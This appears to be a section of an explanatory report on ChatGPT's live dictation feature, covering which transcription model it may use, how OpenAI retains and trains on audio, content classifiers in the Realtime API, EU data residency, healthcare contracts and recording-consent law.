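In November 2026 OpenAI added live dictation to ChatGPT, so text appears as the user speaks. Previously, ChatGPT recorded the whole message before transcribing it. Europa Press' *ChatGPT transcribe lo que dice el usuario a medida que habla* (2026) reports that the feature covers all plans on phones, the web and the desktop app, and that OpenAI also removed the ten-minute limit on recordings. Aubard's *Vous dictez dans ChatGPT ?* (2026) dates the announcement to 18 November and explains that users can show or hide the text by tapping the waveform.

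Neither account names the model. OpenAI's *Voice Dictation* help page says only that the audio goes to "our models". According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), OpenAI had already given dictation a new speech-to-text model in June that handled accents, noise, whispering and mixed languages better. That model has no public name either.

GPT-Realtime-Whisper could handle live dictation in ChatGPT, but this use is unconfirmed. GPT-Live-Transcribe seems more likely, since OpenAI was recommending it for all new live transcription by then. ChatGPT may equally use a model that OpenAI doesn't sell.

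ChatGPT's privacy terms also differ from those for developers. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT dictation audio for as long as the chat stays in the user's history, and may train on it if a consumer has agreed to share recordings. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default.

### Privacy, safeguards and consent

OpenAI runs classifiers that look for harmful content in Realtime API sessions, and it can halt conversations that break its rules. This could be a problem for transcription, because speakers may have good reason to discuss violence or abuse, as in a murder trial or a call to a crisis helpline. OpenAI gives no figures on how often it halts such sessions. An application should tell users when a transcript has stopped, so that they don't assume nobody is speaking.

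The Realtime API supports EU data residency. An eligible customer has to create a new project and select Europe as its region. OpenAI then processes the project's requests in Europe and does not store the requests or responses on its servers. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer after written notice, and its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag.

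Microsoft offers GPT-Realtime-Whisper as a Global Standard deployment, which lets Microsoft process data in any region where it runs the model. Choosing the France Central region therefore doesn't guarantee that the audio stays in the EU.

US clinics have further obligations because transcripts of consultations contain protected health information. OpenAI offers them a Business Associate and Healthcare Addendum, a contract that covers such data on eligible parts of the API. A clinic should confirm that live transcription is eligible before using it in consultations.

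None of these arrangements gives an application permission to record anyone. US federal law generally allows people to record their own calls, but some states, including California, require everyone's consent for confidential calls. In the EU, recordings of identifiable people and transcripts that identify them are personal data. Deleting the audio immediately doesn't resolve these legal issues, because the transcript remains and the application has already sent the audio to another company.

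The application should ask for consent before it sends the first chunk of audio, and again when someone joins a meeting late. It should also tell people if it keeps the recording for a second pass, since someone who agrees to live captions hasn't necessarily agreed to have the recording stored.
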